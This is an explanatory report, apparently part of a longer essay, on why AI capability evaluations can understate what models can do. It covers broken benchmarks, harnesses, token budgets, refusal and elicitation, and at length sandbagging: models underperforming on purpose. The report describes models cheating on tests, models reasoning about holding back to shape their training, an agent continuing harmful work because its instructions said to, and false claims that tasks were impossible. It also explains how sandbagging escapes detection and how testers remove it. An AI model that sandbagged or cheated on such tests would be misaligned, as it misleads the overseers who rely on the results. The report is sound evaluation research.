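A test's sensitivity depends on how often capable systems fail it, and they can fail for reasons unrelated to deception. The task may be impossible as written, the harness may hamper the model, the time or computing budget may run out, the model may refuse, or the testers may never find the prompt or tools that would have worked. Saying that a model "cannot" do something means something different in each case, and a different check would expose the mistake.

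### Broken tasks

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, in 2024 to replace an earlier version with many unfair tests. Each problem comes from an issue report in an open-source project. The model gets the report and the code, and must write a fix without seeing the tests that will grade it. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI removed those that seemed faulty.

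Many faulty problems remained in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that were not in the description. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the description, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not include. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

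The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%. Most of the failures at that score could therefore be due to the tests rather than a lack of ability.

Adding 16 points to every score would not correct the error, because models sometimes pass the faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software version that introduced it. The model had evidently seen information about the solution in training.

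Keeping a known solution for each task, as Anthropic recommends, would not have exposed the `get_annotation` problem. The original programmers' fix passes because they wrote the tests to go with it. Testers also need to check that the scoring accepts other correct solutions, which means reading failed attempts.

OpenAI did this in a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement, and described the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Software read the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 of 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running the tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed a view before they saw the automated analysis. The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks, and the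 engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, since the reviewers did not examine the 445 tasks that the software had not flagged.

Some of these faults make tasks too easy. The engineers judged that tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, but only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so the models must be passing some broken ones. Auditors who look only at failures will miss these faults and only correct scores upward.

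### Unsuitable harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take, so it is not just the share of games the model solves. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports early scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models and includes a study of 160 replays.

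OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled the company because the same model had finished much longer commercial games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when its researchers read the attempts, they at first saw the model dwell on each move and make little progress, as ARC Prize had. Then they noticed that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

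The researchers reran the public games with the reasoning retained and with compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the experiment changed the harness and not the model, so it is good evidence that the harness caused much of the failure. The harness did not cause all of it, because the model still scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester.

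Reading transcripts suggested an explanation, and rerunning the games with different settings tested it. People can solve every game, which proves that the games are solvable, but their success was a poor guide to whether the harness was fair, because people remember what they were thinking from one move to the next.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's best score was 62.7% under the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model saves, and 99.9% under the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, well above its best score under the Standard harness.

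ARC Prize defends both harnesses because they measure different things. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, which makes comparisons fair. The adapter measures what a model can do with features its developer built for it. Someone could conclude from the lower score that Astra cannot play as efficiently as people when its own notes are its only memory, but that would be a poor basis for a safety claim about a product whose users also get the other features. Mixing the two harnesses also distorts comparisons between models. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

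The harness can also change the results of tests of conduct. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of harmful actions by coding agents, tested the model GLM-5.3 under several harnesses. The model completed 96.2% of the harmless tasks under both Mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness, and OpenAI's Codex, but it caused harm on 28.4% of the dangerous tasks under Mini-SWE-agent and 77.0% under Codex. Codex's instructions tell a model to keep going until it has completely resolved the request, and in some runs the model recognised a danger, considered stopping and then cited those instructions as a reason to continue. A model that causes no harm under one harness may therefore cause harm under another, even when it is equally competent under both.

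### Runs that break the rules

Scoring decisions can matter as much as the harness. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how it scores these runs.

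| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model did not complete the task within the rules |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model tried to follow the rules and did not complete the task |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably | The model did not get the required result by any means |

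How to score cheating depends on the harm being evaluated. Extracting hidden code is a kind of hacking, so recording it as an inability would be odd when the claim is about cyberattacks, but it is much less relevant to whether a model could do a researcher's job. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives the model no credit for tasks it might have completed honestly if it had tried. Excluding those runs instead removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

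Testers could learn more by closing the loophole and running the task again. They could also rewrite the instructions, since METR believes that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but METR's test provides little evidence for it.

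### Too little time or compute

Every test stops at some point, and a model that would have succeeded later counts as a failure. In hacking tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that success rates rose steadily with the number of tokens that models could use. Models solved around 8% of AISI's tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks needed 50 million. On software engineering benchmarks, raising the budget from one million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. The Decoder reports a gain of around 22% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, with up to five million tokens.

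Evaluators can check whether a larger token budget might have changed the result by plotting success rate against budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, a failure shows only that the model did not succeed within that budget. If the curve flattened well before that point, a larger budget is unlikely to help, although a different harness might. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular conclude that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

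Testers sometimes have good reasons to keep a token budget small. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress over time, because a fixed limit keeps results comparable. ITPro reports in *AI is getting better at security* that AISI said success rates without the limit are too high for it to calculate time horizons. Results from that series are useful for measuring a trend but would be misleading as an upper limit on what an attacker could do.

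A model can also use up its budget on an early obstacle before it reaches the part of the task that testers care about. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "Cooling Tower", a simulated network for practising attacks on industrial equipment. The model did not complete it, but AISI cautions that this does not necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking such equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections. The result is evidence against the claim that the model could carry out the whole attack alone with 100 million tokens, but it provides almost no evidence about how much the model could help someone who already had access to the industrial controls. Testers could find out by starting the model past the obstacle.

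### Refusal, and tasks in pairs

A model that refuses a dangerous task gets the same score as one that cannot do it. Testers can tell the two apart by adding a harmless task that needs the same skills. A model that fails both tasks probably lacks the skills, while one that fails only the dangerous task may be refusing.

Feng and colleagues built V3AST-Bench on this idea, although they were mainly concerned with the opposite mistake. They wanted to know whether coding agents avoid harm, but an agent can avoid harm through incompetence. For example, if a software package secretly sends passwords to an attacker when it is installed, an agent that fails to install it leaks nothing, however careless the agent is.

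The benchmark has 212 dangerous tasks, each with a "capability twin" that keeps the same work and removes the danger. For example, one dangerous task asks an agent to merge code that has failed a required check, and in its twin the check has passed. The process for each combination of model and harness is as follows:

1. The system attempts the dangerous task four times and its twin four times.
2. Software inspects files, databases and server records to see whether harm occurred and whether the agent finished the work.
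3. The dangerous task counts towards the safety score only if the system completed the twin in all four runs.
4. A single harmful run out of the four counts as harm on that task.

During development, Feng and colleagues also ran each pair of tasks on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, aiming for it to cause harm on the dangerous task and succeed on its harmless twin. This served as a positive control because it showed that both outcomes were possible.

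Counting only the dangerous tasks whose harmless twins a model passes makes a large difference for weak models. With Anthropic's Claude Code as the harness, Qwen3.5-4B passed only 51.9% of the twins and caused harm on 95.5% of the corresponding dangerous tasks. If it had done no harm on the other dangerous tasks, an evaluator who counted all 212 would have reported a harm rate of about 50%. About 95% of the tasks without harm would then have been ones whose twins the model did not reliably complete. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92.0% of the twins and caused harm on 20.9% of the corresponding tasks, so its clean results are much better evidence of restraint.

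A failed twin is ambiguous because the agent may lack the skill or may have refused a harmless request, and the software records the same missing result in both cases. Feng and colleagues suggest that if an agent completes the dangerous task, or causes the harm, but fails the harmless twin, testers should suspect excessive refusal or a mismatch between the two tasks. A person or another model would have to read the transcript to confirm the cause. The safety score leaves out all failed twins, so this ambiguity does not change it, but if an agent refuses many harmless tasks, its score will be based on fewer tasks.

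A more direct way to test ability is to remove the refusals. Developers can train a "helpful-only" version of a model, which complies with requests that the public version would decline. METR received both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version it describes as "railfree". Without such access, an outside evaluator who gets a refusal learns something about the model's safeguards but very little about its ability.

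### Mistaken claims of impossibility

Testers rarely write down why they concluded that a model cannot do something, so it is hard to know how often their reasons are bad. *Skeptic* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a study of robots in simulation, gives an unusually clear record of such reasons. In the study, a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote programs for a robot arm, watched them fail, revised them and passed lessons on to later tasks. The model often gave up with attempts remaining and recorded that the task was physically impossible.

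Sun and colleagues audited these records on 60 tasks and counted a claim of impossibility as false if any system in their comparison succeeded at the task at least 80% of the time. With the original procedure, the model declared an average of 21 tasks impossible per pass through the set, and 19.5 of those claims were false. The table gives five examples, with the same model's best success rate on each task in another run of the experiment.

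| Recorded conclusion | What had happened | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The top drawer stops after 1.9 cm | The gripper had missed the handle | 94% |
| Another task with that drawer is impossible too | The model reused the conclusion about the drawer | 94% |
| The bowl is wider than the gripper | The task was to move a plate | 96% |
| The bowl in the drawer is too wide to grasp | The hand had stopped short and closed on air | 90% |
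| Another task with a bowl is impossible too | The model reused the conclusion about the bowl | 96% |

Several of the claims relied on accurate measurements. The bowl's rim was wider than the gripper, but the robot could pick the bowl up by pinching one edge. In the two borrowed cases, there was no failed attempt behind the claim. A developer makes a similar mistake if it infers from a model's failure on an office network that the model cannot attack industrial equipment.

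Repeating the failure did not expose the error. In one case the program failed to put a bottle in a basket in all 15 trials, and the model concluded that nobody could place a bottle of that shape. A second copy of the model, acting as an independent checker, followed the same description, also failed, and approved the claim. The next task relied on that claim and failed in all 50 trials. Sun and colleagues point out that reproducing a failure cannot distinguish a step that is impossible from one that neither party has managed. A second team of evaluators that uses the first team's harness and prompts cannot make that distinction by reproducing a failure either.

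More effort was not enough either. On seven tasks where the model had failed every trial, Sun and colleagues removed the claims of impossibility from its notes and required it to try three distinct strategies before giving up. It succeeded in 9 of 350 trials. When they gave it strategies and sample code written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, it succeeded in 342 of 350. Two of the seven tasks, opening a bottom drawer and pushing a plate, were ones the model never solved by itself in the main experiment. The claims of impossibility were wrong even though they had remained after the comparison between runs.

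Sun and colleagues added a log of what each action had physically done, for example that the gripper had closed and touched nothing, and a rule that lessons could come only from programs that usually worked. With these changes, false claims fell from 19.5 to 8.5 per run. The remaining ones often involved something the log did not measure. One false claim was that the model could not turn a stove knob, although its program had succeeded in 12 of 15 trials. This error occurred because the log did not record the knob's angle.

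The study used one fairly small model in two simulators, and that model made the mistaken judgments. Human evaluators may be more careful, so the model's error rate should not be applied to them. But the same mistakes could occur in any evaluation where the people explaining a failure have only a score and an incomplete transcript.

### How hard the testers tried

Weak elicitation is the hardest innocent cause of failure to rule out, because it covers every improvement that testers did not think of. In guidance on testing for dangerous autonomy, METR (2024) recommended using the best-performing version of the model and its scaffolding, then sorting the remaining failures into "spurious" bottlenecks, which testers could easily fix, and "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. GPT-4o's tendency to print files so large that they filled its context window looks spurious. Sorting failures takes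 judgment, and METR warns that testers can underestimate a model by treating a fixable failure as real, or overestimate it by treating a real limitation as fixable.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that AISI uses to try to make its researchers' elicitation more consistent. The researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study, find and fix glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try prompting techniques that might help. They can also generate many answers and choose the best, or have several copies of a model criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power would have. An evaluation that skips them may in effect be testing a much weaker model.

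A checklist ensures a minimum of effort, but there is still no principled way to measure how hard evaluators tried. They can report their staff time, the prompts they tested and the tokens they used, but nobody knows how to use these figures to estimate how far the model was from its best performance. Weeks of further work without improvement are also weak evidence that a model is near its limit. In the robot study, extra attempts raised the success rate only to about 3%, and someone watching would reasonably have thought the model could do little better, yet a better idea raised the rate to 98%.

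Positive controls are more informative, but they cannot show what an elicitation method would miss when no one has discovered the model's best strategies.

### What users could extract and what the model might do

How much elicitation is enough depends on whose behaviour the developer wants to bound. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes. "Human-bounding" elicitation puts an upper limit on what people could get out of a model by prompting it, adding tools or training it further. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation puts an upper limit on what the model itself might do in deployment situations that bring out dangerous behaviour. In both, the developer uses a substitute at least as dangerous as the thing it cannot test. A red team stands in for attackers, or a specially prompted or trained version of the model stands in for the model as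 it might behave after release.

The argument about people is easier to make because it compares labour and skills. Redwood gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors. The team probably outnumbers all the lone-wolf terrorists who would misuse the model, and each member is probably more skilled. If this team cannot get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists probably cannot either.

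Outsiders can check much of this argument by asking how many people worked on the elicitation, for how long and with what expertise, and whether those people could fine-tune the model and use a version without refusals. AISI similarly considers attackers' technical ability, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. The comparison between evaluators and attackers is weakest when the attackers are states.

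Hiring more people does much less to bound what a model might do by itself, because the relevant comparison is with the methods the model would find. One of Redwood's more ordinary concerns is that a model may have learned to imitate people, and so attempt a task as a person would when another method would suit it better. On one set of research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as human experts did, so fine-tuning a model on human demonstrations could teach it a worse strategy than the one it would have found. Where a model is better than people at a task, human demonstrators and graders may not recognise its best work.

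A model's aversion to harmful tasks can also lower its score. Redwood expects that helpful-only training would usually remove this aversion if it includes some dangerous tasks, because a general reluctance will show up on those tasks and the training will discourage it. A model that deliberately underperforms only on the most important tests would be much harder to correct. Redwood considers how well elicitation works in these cases to be a messy empirical question.

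The robot study's results support different conclusions about what people could do with the model and what it would do alone. With strategies from Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 342 of 350 trials, so anyone who can supply a strategy should count it as able to do those tasks. On its own, it almost never succeeded. A developer worried only about what the model would do unaided could give weight to that failure if nothing in deployment, such as a shared code library, would supply the missing idea.

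### Improvements after the test

Even a sound comparison between a red team and attackers covers only the tools available when the red team did its work. Scaffolding and training methods improve, and users can apply the better methods to the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings. A safety case that relied on the lower score would have been wrong once anyone used the better settings.

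A red team can stand in for a group of terrorists, but Redwood doubts that it could stand in for the entire machine-learning research community over the following years. A developer can instead forecast how much future tools will raise the model's abilities and leave a margin for the improvement. It can also repeat the evaluation at intervals, so that each one has to cover only the methods available before the next. Redwood notes that red teams can read the same published research as lone attackers, so they can stay ahead of those attackers as methods improve. This argument does not cover private methods or sudden improvements that arrive between evaluations.

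Repeating the tests works only while the developer controls the model. A developer that runs the model on its own secure servers can restrict access or add safeguards if a new evaluation finds a dangerous ability. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that define it) or someone has stolen them, other people can keep improving their copies whatever the evaluation finds. A negative result for an open-weight model therefore needs a margin that covers every improvement users are likely to make while the model remains useful to attackers.

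## Models that underperform on purpose

A sandbagging model underperforms on purpose. It appears to try a task but gets the answer wrong, so its results look like those of a model that lacks the ability. A refusal, by contrast, is visible in the transcript. Better prompts or tools can reveal an ability that weak elicitation missed, but a sandbagging model may keep failing even with them.

A developer could make a model underperform on purpose. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, compare this possibility to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions from regulators. A developer could also cause underperformance by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, suggest that training a model not to refuse might lead it to fail quietly instead of refusing openly.

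Sandbagging is hard to establish because it is a gap between a model's performance and its ability, and testers usually know only the performance. *Propensities Please* (2026) avoids this problem by examining whether a model has a general tendency to sandbag, without claiming that it did so on a particular test.

### Why repeating the test adds little

When a capable model fails a test by bad luck, running the test again gives it another chance to succeed. But a model that fails on purpose will probably fail again, because it may make the same choice in every run.

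Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model that tries succeeds in 80% of runs. A harmless model always fails. Five failures in a row would then lower the probability of danger to less than 0.01%. Now suppose that one in ten dangerous models would sandbag, failing every run on purpose. Five failures would then lower the probability only to about 2.4%, and further runs would barely change it, because the sandbagging models never succeed. To lower it further, testers need a method that works on a model that is holding back.

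### What researchers have observed

Leading models have some of the abilities that sandbagging requires. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites earlier studies in which such models underperformed selectively when instructed to, and others in which some models underperformed strategically as part of spontaneous scheming. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) gave released models varying amounts of information about a training process. With enough information, some reasoned explicitly about holding back to influence the training. They did this more often when they found the information in their environment than when it was in their instructions. The models had more trouble carrying out such plans than thinking of them.

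Because researchers designed all of them, these scenarios do not show that a released model has sandbagged in an ordinary safety test. A lack of confirmed cases is not strong evidence that this has never happened, because successful sandbagging would look like inability. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably could not sandbag without ever being detected unless someone had trained them to, but say they cannot offer strong assurances.

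### Models with a known hidden ability

To test methods against sandbagging, researchers need models whose real abilities they know. Greenblatt and colleagues created password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. Researchers measure the model's performance with the password, then try to recover the same performance without it. This makes a password-locked model a positive control for elicitation, and any remaining gap in performance is what the method failed to recover.

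Fine-tuning on correct solutions recovered most of the hidden performance, often from a single example when the task required a long answer, such as a computer program. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from. Solutions from a weaker model that was often wrong were much less effective, and performance stayed below the level the model reached with the password, however many examples the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

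Testers who have no good solutions but can recognise one can use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the task and training reinforces high-scoring answers. This often worked, but only if the locked model sometimes produced a good answer by itself. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model that almost never solved the problems.

Abilities that a model hides on purpose may be harder to recover than abilities locked behind a password, because the model might follow a more complicated rule for when to hide them. In a small experiment, unlocking models that had hidden an ability from the start of their training took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that learned to hide it later, though the amount was still small.

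*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared several elicitation techniques on standard password-locked models and on a new, more resistant kind. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds, while steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the more resistant models. A developer who had checked its prompting methods only on multiple-choice questions could have missed a hidden programming ability. Combining techniques helped, and the paper recommends fine-tuning whenever testers can do it.

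### A game between two teams

In the experiments above, everyone knew which models were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, studied whether testers could work this out without being told. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to identify which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks. The tasks covered programming, reasoning, science questions, hacking puzzles and tic-tac-toe. The red team also gave some models harmless quirks to mislead the blue team.

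The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. The table gives its estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
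| Oak | Sandbagged only on the hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

To classify a model correctly, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagging model and at 50% or less for a benign one. It classified one of the five models correctly without training and two with it. Tossing a coin for each model would get two and a half right on average. The team may have exaggerated its estimates because of these rules, but that wouldn't explain all its errors. In its first report, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbagging models.

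**Reading transcripts.** The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a real weaker model, so its mistakes looked ordinary, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in them. The benign models looked more suspicious. Software that analysed the transcripts flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on science questions because it was so close to half. Yew was a copy of the small model that the blue team used as a trusted comparison, with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team expected a larger model to do better, so they treated Yew's ordinary failures as signs of sandbagging.

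**Changing the prompt.** The blue team tried many prompts, including some that should not have helped an honest model, such as Bible verses. It correctly suspected Oak after one prompt raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by eight points. But unrelated prompts also raised the scores of benign models, sometimes by more than they raised Cedar's. The team never found a principled way to distinguish a benign model's improvement from that of a model that had been underperforming on purpose.

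**Examining internal activity.** The blue team also used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise a pattern in a model's internal activity. These probes were trained to distinguish honest from dishonest statements. They gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them. After the game, the researchers tried probes trained on examples of sandbagging, which were about as useful as the first ones.

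The blue team had done better in an earlier practice game with simpler models. In 40 person-hours it identified one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the benign ones. Part of the difficulty in the main game therefore came from the red team's efforts to fool the testers. Those efforts are a fair model of a dishonest developer, but they may make the results too pessimistic about sandbagging that nobody intended. The red team's models also did not need to reason in writing about whether to underperform. A model that did might reveal its plan to anyone reading that reasoning.

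### Why removal is easier than detection

Once the blue team could train the models, it fine-tuned them on a single correct solution that a Claude model had written for a task from the evaluation. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with its password, and the team correctly concluded that Cedar was sandbagging. The team ran out of time to try this with Oak on the hacking puzzles. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points, so one demonstration of the right task had restored full performance in both sandbagging models.

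Training on other tasks was less reliable. Cedar sandbagged broadly, and training it on a single science solution raised its score by 17 points on the hacking puzzles and 41 points on tic-tac-toe. Oak sandbagged only on the hacking puzzles, and training it on other tasks had almost no effect on its score there. The blue team saw no improvement and lowered its estimate for Oak from a correct 93% to 49%. It took a second negative result as support for the first, although its method could not have detected selective sandbagging. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests did not raise either model's scores.

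Although one demonstration always removed the sandbagging, it did not reliably show which models had been sandbagging. Benign models sometimes improved too. Baobab, for example, gained ten points on the science questions. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the computer opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the demonstration. Even Oak's 35-point gain overstated its sandbagging, since the password raised its score by only 13 points. Some of the gain must have come from correcting ordinary weak elicitation or from learning something new.

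Testers can remove sandbagging just by making sure that no model still performs below its real ability, but to detect it they must also avoid flagging models that improved for other reasons. A developer that wants to know whether a model is dangerous can skip detection, train every model on the relevant task and use the higher of the scores from before and after training. If the training taught the model something new, the developer will overestimate its original ability, which is safer than underestimating it. Taylor and colleagues recommend this approach for now, but they still want better detection, partly because developers need to know whether models are scheming and whether attempts to remove sandbagging have worked.

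The game does not show how often any of these methods would succeed. It had one blue team and used only ten models across the practice and main games. Both sandbagging models in the main game came from Llama 3.3 70B, and the tasks had clear correct answers. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models that sandbag in pursuit of a goal may resist training in ways that password-locked models do not.

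### Changing the model from the inside

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) looked for internal changes that testers could reverse. They gave four open models the same questions under two sets of instructions, one asking for correct answers and one encouraging wrong ones. They then recorded the activity of the models' attention heads, the components that let a language model draw on earlier parts of its text, and grouped heads whose activity varied together. When the models sandbagged, heads were less strongly connected to the rest of their group in all 16 combinations of model and grouping method.

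Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections raised the sandbagging models' scores more than switching off an equal number of random heads did on average. It lowered scores under honest instructions by at most 1.25 percentage points. Using correct solutions to train small adjustments to those heads raised Mistral-24B's score on MMLU from 24% to 71%, compared with 68% for ordinary fine-tuning. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 16.5% to 77%.

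These experiments are easier than a real audit because the researchers could turn the sandbagging on and off by changing the instructions. If a model sandbags without being instructed to, a tester may not know how to produce a run without sandbagging for comparison. Niyigaba and colleagues also tested password-locked models without using the password. Their method reached 52% on both of the standard ones, while full fine-tuning reached 28% and 18%. But putting five worked examples in the prompt gave 58% and 51%, so their method had no clear advantage over prompting. The researchers do not claim that the changed connections cause sandbagging.

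The poor fine-tuning results seem to conflict with the auditing game, in which one demonstration was enough. The format of the demonstrations may explain some of the difference. Greenblatt and colleagues also needed many examples for multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, whereas the demonstrations in the game were full solutions. Whatever the cause, a developer should not assume that one example will be enough for a new model or task.

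### The argument that training removes underperformance

Redwood Research sets out what a developer would have to show to argue that training had removed any sandbagging from a test result:

1. If the model would sandbag on the test, it also sandbags on the training tasks.
2. The training signal punishes sandbagging, so the model scores worse in training when it holds back.
3. Training removes the behaviour that it punishes.

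If all three are true, the model's score after training should be close to its real ability. Redwood accepts a small remaining gap if the developer leaves a safety margin.

**Whether the behaviour occurs in training.** A developer could collect many tasks and randomly split them between training and testing. With enough tasks, any kind that provokes sandbagging should appear in both sets. But there may be very few tasks that test a dangerous ability. Redwood gives the example of ten tasks split into two sets of five. If a model sandbags only on the task that tests whether it would collude with other AI systems, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set, in which case the model would never sandbag during training.

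Oak's selective sandbagging shows that this can happen, at least in a model built to behave that way. Greenblatt and colleagues got more encouraging results with password-locked models. Training on one part of a hidden ability usually restored the rest, sometimes even when the rest had a different password. But training on a subject where the model was not hiding anything did little to restore its ability in other subjects. Testers therefore need training tasks on which the model would hold back, and they may not know which those are.

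Training on the test tasks themselves solves this problem, but the model may then learn the ability from the training. Redwood's example is a model that behaves harmfully only when it sees the date 2024. Almost any model could learn to do this through training, so its success afterwards would not show that it could do so before.

A model may also be able to tell its own writing from a person's. If so, it could imitate human solutions well during fine-tuning, then go back to sandbagging when it writes its own answers. Redwood suggests mixing human passages into the model's own text at irregular points, so the model cannot predict which kind comes next.

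Fine-tuning on demonstrations punishes sandbagging only if the demonstrations are at least as good as the model's best work. Reinforcement learning punishes it only if graders can tell the model's best work from mediocre work, since otherwise they will reward both. These conditions are not hard to meet for a hacking puzzle with a known solution. But for an open-ended research project, testers may have no ideal solution to show the model and no reliable way to grade its attempts.

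People can partly compensate by working for longer. Redwood points out that a person could spend a week preparing or checking something that a model produces in five minutes. Weaker models can also help if testers can check their answers. Jang and colleagues recovered a hidden programming ability using only the good solutions from a smaller model. Greenblatt and colleagues got much poorer results with a weaker model, but many of its solutions were wrong. Neither remedy helps when the model is so far ahead of people on a task that they cannot recognise success.

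Training on demonstrations could plausibly remove deliberate underperformance. If a model reasons that it is being evaluated and should do badly, training can lower its error by suppressing that reasoning. This should take few examples, just as it takes few to stop a model from refusing requests. Results from password-locked models mostly fit this prediction.

Redwood is less confident that training would remove rare sandbagging. If a model holds back on only a few of many training tasks, correcting this barely improves its overall training score, so training may leave the sandbagging in place. That could be serious if success on any one of those tasks would be dangerous. Some abilities may also not come directly from training. For example, a model trained to learn from experience over days might also be able to do so over months, and developers might have no practical way to train it over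 periods that long. A model could also interfere with the training process itself, though Redwood considers this speculative and thinks it would require very advanced abilities.

A more immediate weakness of reinforcement learning is that it can only strengthen actions the model tries. Jang and colleagues tested this with models they had trained to underperform. When that training had been light, reinforcement learning restored much of the model's ability on a programming benchmark. After heavier training, scores barely changed in the situations where the model held back, although it still performed well elsewhere. Fine-tuning on correct solutions recovered the ability in both cases.

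A developer who saw only the flat scores might conclude that the model could not learn the task, which would be particularly misleading because reinforcement learning is supposed to be one of the more thorough ways to elicit a model's abilities. Jang and colleagues could detect the underperformance by having another AI system review the answers, or by adding random noise to the model's weights and checking whether its scores improved. They caution that these models reasoned openly about underperforming and that subtler ones might be harder to catch. Testers could also suggest a strategy and check whether the model follows it competently, which Redwood thinks would prevent the most blatant cases.

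Redwood considers experiments better evidence than theory that training removes sandbagging. Developers would build several different kinds of sandbagging model, apply their usual training to each, and check whether it recovers the known ability. If the training works every time, it will probably also work on a similar model whose ability is unknown. But someone designed all of these test models to underperform.

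### Other reasons to think a model is trying

A developer may instead argue that the model is unlikely to be sandbagging. Redwood lists three kinds of evidence for this: the model cannot plan to sandbag, its scores fit the trend set by earlier models, and it does not score unexpectedly low on particular tasks.

**A model may be unable to plan deliberate underperformance.** In an undated post, Redwood wrote that models were barely capable of the deceptive reasoning required and probably could not do it reliably. Jang and colleagues' results make this hard to assume about current leading models, but it remains a good reason to doubt that small or old models underperform on purpose.

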